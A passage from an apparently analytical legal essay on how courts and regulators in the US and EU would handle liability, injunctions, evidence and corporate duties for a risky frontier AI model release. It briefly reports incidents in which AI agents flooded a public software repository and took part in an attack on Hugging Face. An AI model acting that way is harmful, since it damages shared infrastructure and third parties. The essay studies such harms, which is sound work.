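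The hospitals could easily show that the harm would be irreparable, because money cannot bring back a patient who dies and the developer could not pay for the full loss. But a 1.0% chance of harm does not make it likely, however permanent the damage. If the developer planned to publish the model's weights, the hospitals could argue that losing the ability to recall the model is itself a certain and irreversible injury. A judge might answer that this loss hurts nobody until somebody misuses a copy.

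Dropping the likelihood requirement creates a different problem, because the judge must then decide whether the scientific questions are serious. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009) considers an older test under which a plaintiff who faces far greater hardship than the defendant needs only to raise "serious questions" about the defendant's conduct. The destruction of the Earth outweighs any delay to an experiment, so the decision depends on those questions. Johnson argues that a judge can't check the physics, and that every expert has a stake because physicists fear either for their jobs or for their lives.

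Multiplying the probability by the loss does not solve the judge's problem. If human extinction is an infinite loss, any probability above zero gives an infinite expected loss. Johnson points out that physicists' assurance of "no risk of any significance whatsoever" could mean a probability of zero or one in a trillion, which would give opposite answers. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner once used a very conservative figure of $600 trillion for the cost of extinction, which makes the expected loss from a one-in-a-trillion risk only $600.

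The calculation is more useful for the invented release because its loss is finite. As under the Hand formula, the missing tests would justify a delay unless the court also counted what users lose by waiting. *Winter* usually prevents a judge from making this comparison because it requires a showing that injury is likely. That threshold protects companies from suits over every remote danger, but it also leaves courts unable to stop a release that is unlikely to cause harm but has a large expected harm. A legislature can address this by letting a regulator act on a risk before anyone can show that injury is likely.

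### The European regime for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model is in this class if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. They can demonstrate compliance by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. OpenAI has signed the Code, while Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not.

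#### What a developer decides and records

Under the Code's safety chapter, a signatory must decide how much risk it will accept before it knows whether a particular model meets that standard. It defines tiers of risk, usually by what a model can do, and allows a safety margin for uncertainty in its tests. It then evaluates the model for four specified dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The signatory may release the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must add safeguards, restrict the model or hold it back.

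The signatory records this decision in a Model Report, which must contain the test results, the reasons for proceeding, the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold, and how the company made the decision, including any outside influence. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, normally receives the report by the time the model goes on the EU market.

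In this report, the hypothetical developer would have had to explain why two weeks of tests left a sufficient safety margin when its own framework required six. It could not honestly have omitted the evaluator's objection if that objection bore on the results. California's SB 53 also requires a summary of risk assessments. In the European report, the developer must go further and defend its conclusion that the remaining risk is acceptable, although it still chooses most of the tiers itself.

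#### What the Commission can do

Developers don't need the European Commission's permission to release a model, but since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and require changes. If an evaluation produces a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can ask the provider to add safeguards. It can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These are requests under the EU AI Act, but the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one.

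The Future of Life Institute's *Article 101* puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can impose a fine only if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. If the invented developer's turnover was €500 million or less, its maximum fine would be €15 million, well below the $40 million it saved by cutting the tests. The developer would probably worry more about an order to withdraw the model.

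An implementing regulation that took effect on 10 August sets out the procedure. It covers access to models, independent experts and a provider's right to see the file and answer preliminary findings, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The law firm CMS wrote that an earlier draft would let the Commission require access to source code, weights and hosting infrastructure. With such access, the Commission could repeat a developer's tests.

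#### What the Commission has done so far

As of late November 2026, the Commission does not appear to have fined a provider or restricted a general-purpose model under these powers. Its known work is mostly writing guidance and rules, monitoring signatories and receiving reports. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI reported July's attack on Hugging Face to the AI Office, but not a May incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software repository, with hundreds of packages.

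LawAI attributes the difference partly to unclear law. The Act's definition of a serious incident was written for finished AI systems, and "serious harm to property" may cover only physical damage. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but they don't bind courts. The Act's coverage is also clear only for models on the EU market. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release, although GPT-5.6 Sol, which it released in July, was also involved. The Commission might therefore have much less power over an incident that involved only internal models.

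### How American courts would review a regulator

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that Congress would have to pass a new law before an agency could require approval for model releases. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect clear authority from Congress when an agency claims a power of great economic or political importance. If Congress created such an agency, courts would normally review its decisions under the Administrative Procedure Act. Three Supreme Court cases show how closely courts would examine those decisions.

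In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court found that a federal agency had acted arbitrarily when it withdrew a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. The agency thought the rule would achieve little because most manufacturers planned to install belts that drivers could easily detach, but it had not explained why it did not simply require airbags. An agency must examine the relevant data and give a rational explanation that connects the facts to its choice. An agency that blocked the hypothetical release would therefore have to explain why limiting access to a few vetted customers was not a sufficient precaution, and one that approved it would have to answer the evaluator's objection.

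*Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, decided the same month, concerned nuclear waste. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that permanent storage would release no radiation into the environment. Nobody could prove this, but the Commission had acknowledged the uncertainty and explained its assumption. The Supreme Court upheld the assumption, and wrote that a court must generally be "at its most deferential" when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. A forecast that a model's safeguards will withstand attackers for the next year is a prediction of this kind. If one expert put the risk at 0.1% and another at 5%, a judge would not choose between them, but could ask whether the agency had acknowledged the disagreement.

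Courts have taken a similar approach to deliberate misuse. The ELR's *Tri-Valley CAREs v. U.S. Department of Energy* (2012) summarises a challenge to a California laboratory for research on dangerous pathogens. The appeals court accepted the department's assessment that the threat of terrorists stealing and releasing a pathogen would have no significant impact. The case concerned whether the department had properly studied environmental effects, so it does not show how a court would treat a direct ban on a technology.

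*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) concerned fishing companies that objected to paying for government observers on their boats. The Supreme Court used the case to end *Chevron* deference, its 40-year-old practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, although Congress can still expressly leave some choices to an agency. Courts still defer to agencies' scientific predictions, and the Supreme Court again cited *Baltimore Gas* with approval in a 2025 railway case, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*.

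| Question before the court | Leading case | How a judge would approach it |
|---|---|---|
| Does "deploy" include internal use? | *Loper Bright* | Decides independently |
| May the agency count lost benefits to users when it judges a risk unreasonable? | *Loper Bright* | Decides independently, unless Congress left the choice to the agency |
| Why did the agency reject staged access? | *State Farm* | Requires a reasoned explanation |
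| Did the agency consider the evaluator's objection? | *State Farm* | Checks the record and the agency's answer |
| How likely is an attacker to defeat the safeguards? | *Baltimore Gas* | Accepts a reasoned prediction that admits its uncertainty |

A developer that expects to lose on the science has a reason to argue about the wording of the law instead. It might say that a lightly modified version of an approved model is not a "new" model, so the agency had no power to examine it. It could also claim that the restriction violates the First Amendment, a question on which judges do not defer to agencies. Mark and Scher think the amendment probably protects algorithms but not weights, and that an approval system with proper procedural safeguards would probably survive such a challenge.

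Developers can also get into court more easily than potential victims can. If an agency blocks a release, the developer has an obvious injury, while a hospital that objects to an approval faces much the same difficulty as Hunt. If the agency does nothing about a dangerous release, courts presume under *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that they cannot review its inaction. An agency is therefore more likely to have to defend an overcautious decision than a lax one, which could make it more willing to approve releases.

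### The suspension of Fable 5

In June 2026, an export-control directive led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the clearest American example of a government order halting a frontier model. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that the Commerce Department imposed the directive in a private letter. The letter required permission only for access by foreign nationals, but Anthropic complied by shutting down both models completely.

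Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern and that officials had described a bypass only verbally. Anthropic believed the bypass consisted of asking Fable 5 to read some software and fix its flaws. The company said this had exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) adds that a trusted partner, which CNN identified as Amazon, had reported the bypass.

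An unexplained letter would be hard to defend under *State Farm*, because an agency would have to say what it had found, why that finding was more serious than what existing models could do, and why a narrower restriction would not work. But the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts these decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act's rules on judicial review, so Anthropic could not simply have relied on *State Farm*. It could still have argued that the department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Ghaffary and Eastland note that the order raised legal questions about whether export controls can govern access to an AI model at all.

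No court answered those questions, because the parties negotiated. The department eased the restrictions on Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted those on both models four days later. News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026) quotes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the department had evaluated the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. He wrote in a public post that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. According to NDTV Profit, neither side described the technical changes behind the reversal, so outsiders cannot tell whether the model became safer or the officials changed their assessment.

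Anthropic wrote that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts.

### How European courts would review the Commission

A developer could challenge a Commission restriction in the EU's General Court and appeal on points of law to the Court of Justice. When a decision rests on a complex technical assessment, EU judges look for a manifest error, a mistake serious enough to make the assessment implausible. They don't substitute their own view of the science. But since the merger case *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005), they have also checked whether the evidence was accurate, reliable and consistent, and whether it included everything relevant.

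The leading case on precaution is *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002). Farmers gave animals the antibiotic virginiamycin to make them grow faster, and EU governments banned the practice because they feared it would produce bacteria that human medicines could not kill. The court upheld the ban, although the EU's scientific committee had advised that there was no immediate risk. It held that public authorities may act before science has fully established a danger, but not on a "purely hypothetical" risk. They need as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allow, and must give reasons of comparable scientific quality if they reject their experts' advice.

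In the invented case, the Commission could probably meet the *Pfizer* standard if its own testers had used the model to break into a replica of a hospital's network. A restriction based only on four missing weeks of tests would be weaker, since nobody knows what those tests would have shown. The Commission could instead rely on the developer's failure to assess the risk properly, which breaches the Act whatever the risk turns out to be.

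In *Pfizer* and *Baltimore Gas*, the courts gave regulators similar freedom when the science is uncertain, although *Pfizer* upheld a ban and *Baltimore Gas* upheld an assumption that helped nuclear plants obtain licences. Neither case requires a regulator to choose caution.

EU judges have a wider power over fines. The European Commission's *Article 101* gives the Court of Justice "unlimited jurisdiction" to cancel, reduce or increase a fine. The court could accept the Commission's assessment of the invented model and still decide that €15 million was too much or too little. It would probably look closely at the evaluator's written objection, which would help show whether the company acted negligently or intentionally.

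The Commission must take a developer's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine, and must give the developer a hearing before it decides. The hospitals would have no equivalent right. To challenge a Commission decision addressed to someone else, they would normally have to show that it concerned them directly and individually, which is very hard for anyone who shares a risk with everybody else.

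### When an agency relies on the developer's tests

A court that accepts an agency's judgment isn't necessarily accepting the developer's. The legislature gave the agency the task, its officials do not earn more from an early launch, and it must explain its decisions in public. The case for trusting developers directly rests mainly on their technical knowledge and must be justified separately. But the court is in effect accepting the developer's judgment when the agency knows only what the developer has told it.

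Even when officials make the formal decision, a company can control some of the facts they base it on, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX. The US aviation regulator let Boeing employees carry out much of the aircraft's certification. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the regulator about the software later involved in both crashes. As a result, the regulator left information about that software out of a key report on pilot training.

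*Tri-Valley CAREs* is an even clearer case, because the Department of Energy was assessing its own pathogen laboratory. The regulator the court deferred to was also the agency that wanted to build the laboratory.

An AI regulator could put a court in the same position without any dishonesty. Suppose the invented developer had needed approval and had sent the agency its one-page summary, without the evaluator's objection. The agency approves the release and gives a sensible explanation. A reviewing court normally considers only the record that was before the agency, so it would see nothing wrong and would defer to the agency's prediction under *Baltimore Gas*. The court would in effect be relying on the developer's choice of what to include.

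An agency can prevent this by obtaining the full results, repeating the tests that matter most to the decision, and stating which claims it has not checked. The repeated tests would give a court some independent evidence to defer to. In Europe, the Commission can do this because it has the power to evaluate models with outside experts, but until it uses that power, it will depend mainly on the developers' Model Reports.

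A regulator's reliance on a developer's data would matter most if Congress made federal approval a defence to claims for damages. In *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), the Supreme Court barred patients from suing under state law over a consultant's alleged lies to the Food and Drug Administration, because policing such fraud is the agency's job. If courts treated an AI regulator the same way, only the agency could punish the developer for failing to show it the evaluator's objection, and the hospitals could not base a claim on that failure.

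## Proof and expert evidence

A hospital that sued the hypothetical developer would start with very little evidence. It would know that its computers had failed and perhaps who had attacked them. The developer would hold the customer's exchanges with the model, the test results, the evaluator's objection and the messages in which executives chose the launch date. Because the hospital has the burden of proof, gaps in the evidence count against it, even those that only the developer could have filled.

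It may be impossible to explain why a model helped an attacker. Ramakrishnan thinks this matters less than many scholars assume. Courts judge human mistakes without neuroscientific evidence, and in suits over car design they look at the manufacturer's policies, its release decisions and the car's overall fatality rate. Jurors could likewise decide, without knowing what happened inside the model, that a developer tested it too little.

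Experts can also rerun a model, which they can't do with a human decision. If the developer has kept the exact version and the logs, experts can repeat the customer's requests a thousand times, with and without a safeguard, and count how often the model helps. The results would show whether the safeguard would have blocked those requests, but not whether the customer would have given up once blocked.

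### Whether more tests would have prevented the attack

To win in negligence, the hospitals must link the attack to the four missing weeks of tests, not just to the model. Those tests would have prevented only about 40% of such disasters. Statistics alone would probably prove the link only if the tests would have prevented more than half, meaning that skipping them more than doubled the risk. In 1995 a federal appeals court applied similar reasoning in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, a suit over birth defects and a drug for morning sickness. The plaintiffs had to show that the drug more than doubled the risk, and they could not. With only statistics, the hospitals would probably lose too, even if the jury agreed that skipping the tests was negligent.

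Evidence about this particular attack could change the figure. Suppose the hospitals' experts put these probabilities on each step, assuming the earlier ones happened:

- 90% that the missing tests would have revealed the ability the customer used
- 80% that the developer would then have added a block
- 80% that the block would have stopped him
- 90% that he would not have succeeded with another company's model

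Multiplying these probabilities gives about 52%, just enough to meet the standard of proof. If the last probability drops to 80%, the result falls to 46%, which is not enough. Jurors seldom multiply probabilities like this, but a defence expert might do it for them.

Courts often relax the rules on causation when requiring strict proof would defeat a whole class of plausible claims, and Ramakrishnan expects some to do so for AI. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a naval hospital gave a woman twice the maximum dose of a drug, and she died of a rare lung disease. It was hard to rule out that the correct dose would have killed her too. Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain type of accident more likely, and that type of accident happens, jurors may infer that the negligence caused it. The developer's tests were meant to catch dangers such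 as cyberattacks, so this reasoning could allow the hospitals' claim to reach a jury despite the 40% figure.

In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and son drowned in a hotel pool that had neither a lifeguard nor the warning sign required in place of one. No one saw them drown. The California Supreme Court made the hotel prove that its breach had not caused the deaths, partly because a lifeguard would have seen what happened. A developer that skips a test creates the same difficulty, because the results would have been the best evidence of what the test would have found. Shifting the burden of proof to the developer would help a real hospital that had no reliable probabilities. It might not help on the invented figures, because the developer could point to a 60% chance that the attack would have happened anyway.

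Judges are more willing to be lenient about causation when the defendant was clearly careless and the plaintiff has gathered all the evidence reasonably available. The evaluator's written objection therefore helps the hospitals on causation, even though it isn't direct evidence of it.

Courts could instead compensate the hospitals for the lost chance of avoiding the harm. The hospitals would receive 40% of their loss, or $8 billion, which is still more than the company is worth. Many states allow such awards in medical malpractice cases, but courts have rarely allowed them in other kinds of cases.

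### Getting hold of the records

Discovery is the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. The hospitals could use it to obtain logs, test results and internal messages, as long as their requests were proportionate to the needs of the case. They would first have to sue, and the judge might delay discovery until she had decided whether to dismiss the case.

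Judges protect trade secrets with protective orders, which might let only outside lawyers and experts see a document, or require them to inspect computer code on a machine with no internet connection. A model's weights need more care because a leak could be dangerous as well as costly. Experts could query the model on the developer's own computers instead of receiving a copy of the weights. Protective orders can also harm the public by keeping other developers, regulators and future victims from learning about a newly discovered danger.

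Users' privacy is also at risk. In November 2025 a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to give 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations to newspapers and other plaintiffs suing it over copyright. A hospital would need far fewer conversations if it could identify the attacker's account.

If the developer has lost or deleted records, a judge can sometimes tell jurors to assume the records were unfavourable to it. For electronic records, federal courts allow this adverse inference only if the company meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence. If the company was merely careless, the judge can order only milder measures, such as letting the plaintiff tell jurors about the loss. A company's duty to preserve records generally begins only when it should expect a lawsuit, so before then it could usually delete old logs routinely. An adverse inference is also available only for records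 that once existed, so it would not cover the last four weeks of tests, which the developer never ran.

Discovery and adverse inferences are most useful in disputes about what the company did and knew. When experts disagree about the science, discovery can at least give both sides the same data. An adverse inference might establish that a deleted test had gone badly, but it can't show how well that test predicts a real attack.

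### When the experts disagree

The Supreme Court's 1993 ruling in *Daubert* made federal judges responsible for keeping unreliable expert testimony from juries. Judges ask whether anyone can test the expert's method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it goes wrong, and whether the field accepts it. Since 2023, Federal Rule of Evidence 702 has expressly required the party offering an expert to show that the testimony is more likely than not to be reliable. California judges similarly exclude speculative opinions, while New York courts still ask mainly whether a new scientific method is generally accepted.

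A judge would probably allow testimony from an expert who ran the missing tests on the released model and reported the results. The judge would be more likely to exclude a claim that those tests would have cut the risk of disaster from 1.0% to 0.6%, because too few disasters have happened to check the error rate of the method behind that estimate. The developer's experts would have the same problem if they claimed the risk was negligible. But excluding both estimates would hurt the hospitals more, because they have the burden of proof.

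Under *Daubert*, judges decide whether an expert's methods are reliable, not which expert is right. If opposing experts both used reliable methods and still disagree, the jury hears both. Jurors may then rely on the experts' credentials or manner, which are poor guides to a dispute that remains unresolved in the field.

Plaintiffs may also struggle to find an expert. Ramakrishnan points out that former employees of frontier developers founded many of the leading outside testing organisations, and that some probably still own shares in their old employers. These organisations also depend on developers for access to models. An expert who testified for a hospital might lose that access.

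A judge can appoint her own experts. In 1996 a federal judge overseeing thousands of suits over silicone breast implants appointed four scientists, who reported two years later that the evidence did not show that implants caused the diseases at issue. They had many studies of patients to review. A panel on frontier AI would have much less evidence, but it could still explain why one expert puts a risk at 0.1% and another at 5%. It could propose an experiment to help resolve a disagreement about the model's abilities, though more tests of the model won't help if the experts disagree about how many criminals would try an attack. A panel is also safer than a single appointed expert, because jurors might assume that one expert speaks for all scientists even when scientists disagree.

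### California's ban on blaming the AI

California's AB 316, which Governor Newsom signed in October 2025, removes one argument about causation. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), a staff analysis of the bill, describes it as largely preemptive because no court had yet tested the defence. Lawmakers worried that a company might call its AI's behaviour an independent cause, which can break the legal link between the company's carelessness and the harm.

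The statute allows the developer to dispute causation and foreseeability, raise other defences, and argue that someone else was at fault. A plaintiff suing for negligence must still prove carelessness and causation, so the final text doesn't support the objection from TechNet, which represents technology executives, that the bill risked creating strict liability.

Separating the banned argument from permitted ones is harder. A developer may not argue that it isn't responsible because the model acted on its own, but it can apparently still use much of the same evidence to argue that no careful company could have predicted what the model did. DLA Piper's *California delivers a new batch of AI-related legislation* (2025) notes that it isn't clear how courts will interpret the ban.

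AB 316 would do little to help the hospitals if the customer directed the attack himself, because the developer would blame him rather than the model. Jurors would then divide the fault. Under California's general rules, a developer found 20% at fault might have to pay all of an injured patient's medical bills if the customer had no money, but only 20% of the award for pain and suffering.

### Disclosure and presumptions in Europe

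The European Union's new product liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), makes much larger changes to proof. A correction published in May 2026 brought its start forward by a day, so it covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. An older model may come under the new rules if its developer substantially modifies or updates it later, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

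An injured person must first present enough evidence to make the claim plausible. The court must then order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, but only what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets. It can also require the developer to present the evidence in an easily understandable form, which matters when the developer is disclosing a huge collection of test logs. The developer can also ask for evidence from the injured person.

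The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the court presumes a defect if

- the developer fails to disclose relevant evidence it was required to disclose
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that type of damage
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances

If a product is defective and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court presumes causation. In technically complex cases, the court also presumes a defect or causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but faces excessive difficulty in proving it, even after disclosure. This second presumption could matter a lot in Germany, where a judge normally has to be convinced that a fact is true, but it may change little in Ireland, where the ordinary civil standard is already "more likely than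 not". The developer can rebut all of these presumptions.

Patients injured in the hypothetical attack could avoid much of the 40% problem because they would have to link their injuries to a defect in the model, not to the missing tests. The developer's voluntary framework isn't a mandatory safety rule, so breaching it would not create a presumption. Breaching the AI Act's testing duties might create one if courts treat those duties as product safety requirements. The customer's crime would not reduce what the developer owed the patients.

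European courts can also make these findings without a scientific consensus. Mondaq's *Defective by Design* describes a 2017 case, *Sanofi Pasteur*, in which the EU's Court of Justice let national courts infer a vaccine's defect and its role in an illness from serious, specific and consistent evidence. In a 2015 case about pacemakers, the court held that a device could count as defective because it belonged to a group with an unusually high failure rate. That reasoning could suit AI well, since every user of a given version uses the same weights.

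#### How far member states have enacted it

At least four of the 27 member states had enacted the directive by late November 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished in August, with draft laws in twelve other states and no known public progress in five. Germany published its law on 27 October. Ireland, where several American technology companies have their European headquarters, had not published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). If a state misses the deadline, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but a claimant generally can't enforce the directive itself against a private company.

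The national laws may also differ. The Finnish and Swedish proposals seem to require less than "excessive difficulties", and Reed Smith thinks courts may have to decide whether the directive allows this.

German law shows how a court might examine a frontier developer's secrets. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) explains that a court can have an independent expert examine source code or training data and let the claimant's lawyers, but not the claimant, see the evidence. The judge then decides how much of the expert's report to admit. German courts can also order third parties, which might include an outside evaluator, to disclose evidence, though a third party can refuse to reveal trade secrets.

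At a parliamentary hearing reported in Deutscher Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026), the law professor Gerhard Wagner predicted that the threat of court-ordered disclosure would encourage companies to share evidence before a suit, if only to discourage hopeless claims. That threat gives companies a reason to reveal good test results, but also a reason not to run tests they expect to go badly.

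### Why a developer might prefer not to know

Liability can discourage developers from investigating dangers, which Ramakrishnan considers one of the most serious defects of relying on it. A developer that investigates a danger can later cite its diligence, but it also creates evidence that the danger was real and that it knew. That evidence can expose it to punitive damages as well as compensation. Makers of drugs and cars have similar incentives, but regulators push them to test. Frontier developers face less pressure to do so, although society depends on them to discover risks that few outsiders can study.

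Suppose the invented developer suspects that one more test would reveal a weakness, which it could fix for $20 million. If it releases the model without running the test, the hospitals would have a 30% chance of winning after a disaster. If it has a bad result on record and releases the model unfixed, they would have a 90% chance. The company can lose at most $5 billion, and the chance of disaster is 1%, so its expected liability is $15 million if it skips the test and $45 million if it runs the test but doesn't fix the weakness. If it ran the test and found the weakness, it would therefore pay for the fix. But skipping the test saves it $5 million plus the cost of the test, even though the expected harm to everyone is $200 million.

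The rules of causation can also favor developers that choose a more dangerous type of release. If a criminal uses a model through an API, the logs may show which model it was, but if he runs a copy of published weights, his victims may never be able to prove which one he used. Under negligence law, a developer that publishes weights without a good reason at least risks being found careless. That risk would be absent under strict liability, so Ramakrishnan doesn't think strict liability would solve the problem.

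*Catastrophic Liability* argues more hopefully that thorough safety records reduce a responsible company's liability. It relies partly on research in the nuclear industry, in which judges, lawyers and insurers said that good documentation helped operators. The two views can both be correct, because records help a company that acts on what it finds and hurt one that doesn't. But nuclear operators already have to test and report to a regulator, so their experience is weak evidence about a company that can choose not to test.

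### Proposed remedies

#### Compulsory tests and records

A law that required particular tests would remove the choice to skip them. It would also fix the gap in the rules on missing evidence, because the lack of a required test result would itself prove a breach. The main difficulty is keeping the list of tests current, since a company could run every test on it and still ignore a newer danger. According to research cited in *Catastrophic Liability*, Japan's nuclear governance before the 2011 Fukushima disaster encouraged the "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge beneath formal compliance. The law could also require developers to record which dangers they had considered and why they had not tested for some of them, so that an outsider could question the omissions.

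#### Protection for whistleblowers

SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report certain dangers to the authorities or to managers who can investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The evaluator who objected would probably qualify if the developer employed her, but perhaps not if she worked for an outside testing firm. The protection doesn't clearly extend to an employee who gives documents to the hospitals' lawyers. A whistleblower can reveal a warning that managers suppressed or tell a court which tests they cancelled, but she can't supply the results those tests would have produced.

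#### A limited privilege for safety reports

A privilege would let developers keep some safety analyses out of court, so that staff could write frankly. Congress created a similar privilege for hospitals in 2005, protecting reports that they prepare for patient safety organisations but leaving ordinary medical records available to plaintiffs. Courts have been reluctant to create such a privilege themselves. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), a federal appeals court refused to protect a shipping company's routine safety reviews, finding that companies have good reasons to carry them out even without a privilege.

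A privilege for AI would have to be narrow. If it covered the evaluator's objection, the hospitals would lose their best evidence, and a developer could hide any warning by putting it in a safety report. The privilege might reasonably cover an analysis that the developer wrote after an incident and promptly gave to a regulator, while leaving the logs, test results and earlier warnings open to discovery. Such a rule would encourage companies to learn from accidents but would do little to make them look for dangers before releasing a model.

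#### Inferences against those who did not look

A court could instead let jurors infer that a skipped test would have revealed the danger. In the example of the $20 million weakness, this inference would make testing cheaper than not testing if it raised the hospitals' chance of winning from 30% to more than 40%, ignoring the cost of the test itself. But after an accident, it is easy to think of a test that would have predicted it, so the inference would be fairest for tests that the developer had promised to run or that a comparable company was already running.

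Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider extra damages for developers that fail to investigate and disclose harms or to hire independent investigators. He also suggests penalizing a developer for a catastrophe if it omitted a precaution that a comparable company used and the omission was plausibly a cause. Extra damages would make no difference to the hypothetical developer after a $20 billion disaster, because ordinary damages would already bankrupt it. He therefore raises the possibility of making directors and officers personally liable for catastrophes. He doubts that even this would overcome the incentive not to know, and wants the law to require developers to investigate, with independent parties checking their work before anyone is hurt.

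## Whether courts should defer to developers

American courts rarely ask whether a board of directors made a wise decision, as long as the directors were honest, informed and free of conflicts of interest. A developer facing the hospitals' lawsuit would like the court to treat its release decision the same way.

### The business judgment rule

Under the business judgment rule, courts presume that directors acted in good faith, on an informed basis and in the honest belief that their decision served the company (*Aronson v. Lewis*, Delaware Supreme Court, 1984). The presumption applies only if the directors have no personal interest in the decision and are independent of anyone who does. If the presumption stands, courts uphold any decision that has a rational business purpose.

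The Illinois case *Shlensky v. Wrigley* (1968) shows how far courts can defer to a company's management. A shareholder in the Chicago Cubs sued, claiming that the baseball team was losing money because its president, Philip Wrigley, refused to install lights for night games, which every other major league team played. Wrigley allegedly thought baseball was a daytime sport and that night games would harm the neighbourhood. The court dismissed the suit because the shareholder had not alleged fraud, illegality or a conflict of interest.

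A shareholder can overcome the presumption by showing any of the following:

- most of the directors had a personal stake in the decision, or depended on someone who did
- they acted in bad faith
- they were grossly negligent in informing themselves, as in *Van Gorkom*
- the decision had no rational business purpose

Delaware courts then usually require the directors to prove that the decision was entirely fair to the company. Judges developed that test for mergers and deals with insiders, where they can examine the price, so it would be awkward to apply to the release of a model.

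The business judgment rule covers only actual decisions. A board that never discussed dangerous capabilities can't rely on it, and its shareholders would sue for breach of the duty of oversight. The hypothetical developer's directors did approve the release. They would keep the rule's protection even if they owned shares, because they would gain only as other shareholders did. But a director would have a conflict of interest if their other business had a contract that depended on the launch date.

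The business judgment rule protects directors against claims made on the company's behalf, but it does not protect the company against claims by people it injures. A railway that skips brake inspections can't defeat an injured passenger's claim by showing that its board deliberated carefully.

Even directors lose the protection of the business judgment rule if they personally take part in injuring an outsider. In *Frances T. v. Village Green Owners Association* (1986), the board of a California housing complex ordered a resident to disconnect outdoor lights she had installed after a burglary. An intruder attacked her that night. The California Supreme Court let her sue the directors personally for negligence because the rule did not remove their ordinary duty not to endanger other people.

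Injuries to outsiders can still lead to claims that the rule covers. Petrin's *AI Accountability from the Outside In* (2026) describes how a company's liability for harm caused by AI can lead to claims against its directors. If the developer paid the hospitals, its shareholders could sue the board to recover the money, and the rule would apply only to that suit. Most writing on "AI judgment rules" is about boards that use AI to help make decisions, which is a different question.

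### Public benefit corporations

Directors of a public benefit corporation have to balance shareholders' financial interests, the company's stated public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct materially affects. Hospitals exposed to cyberattacks could easily be among those people. But section 365 of Delaware's corporation law makes the balance they strike very hard to challenge. A director meets her duties if her decision was informed and disinterested, unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" it. This standard is close to the business judgment rule, although the directors have to consider more people's interests.

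The people who benefit from the balancing duty cannot enforce it. Under Section 365, directors owe them no duty on account of their interests. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and they must together own at least 2% of the company's shares. If the company is listed on a stock exchange, $2 million worth of shares is enough when that is less than 2%. If the invented developer's directors weighed the danger to hospitals badly, the hospitals would have no claim under the statute.

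### OpenAI's terms with two attorneys general

OpenAI's directors have less freedom than this on safety. In October 2025 the company reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation controlled by its nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed the plan and agreed, on conditions, not to object. In *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the Delaware Department of Justice explains that the state's attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

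The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed, requires that on safety and security issues the corporation's directors consider only its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee has an effective right of approval over the corporation's actions on these issues. It can halt a release even when the model is within the company's own risk thresholds.

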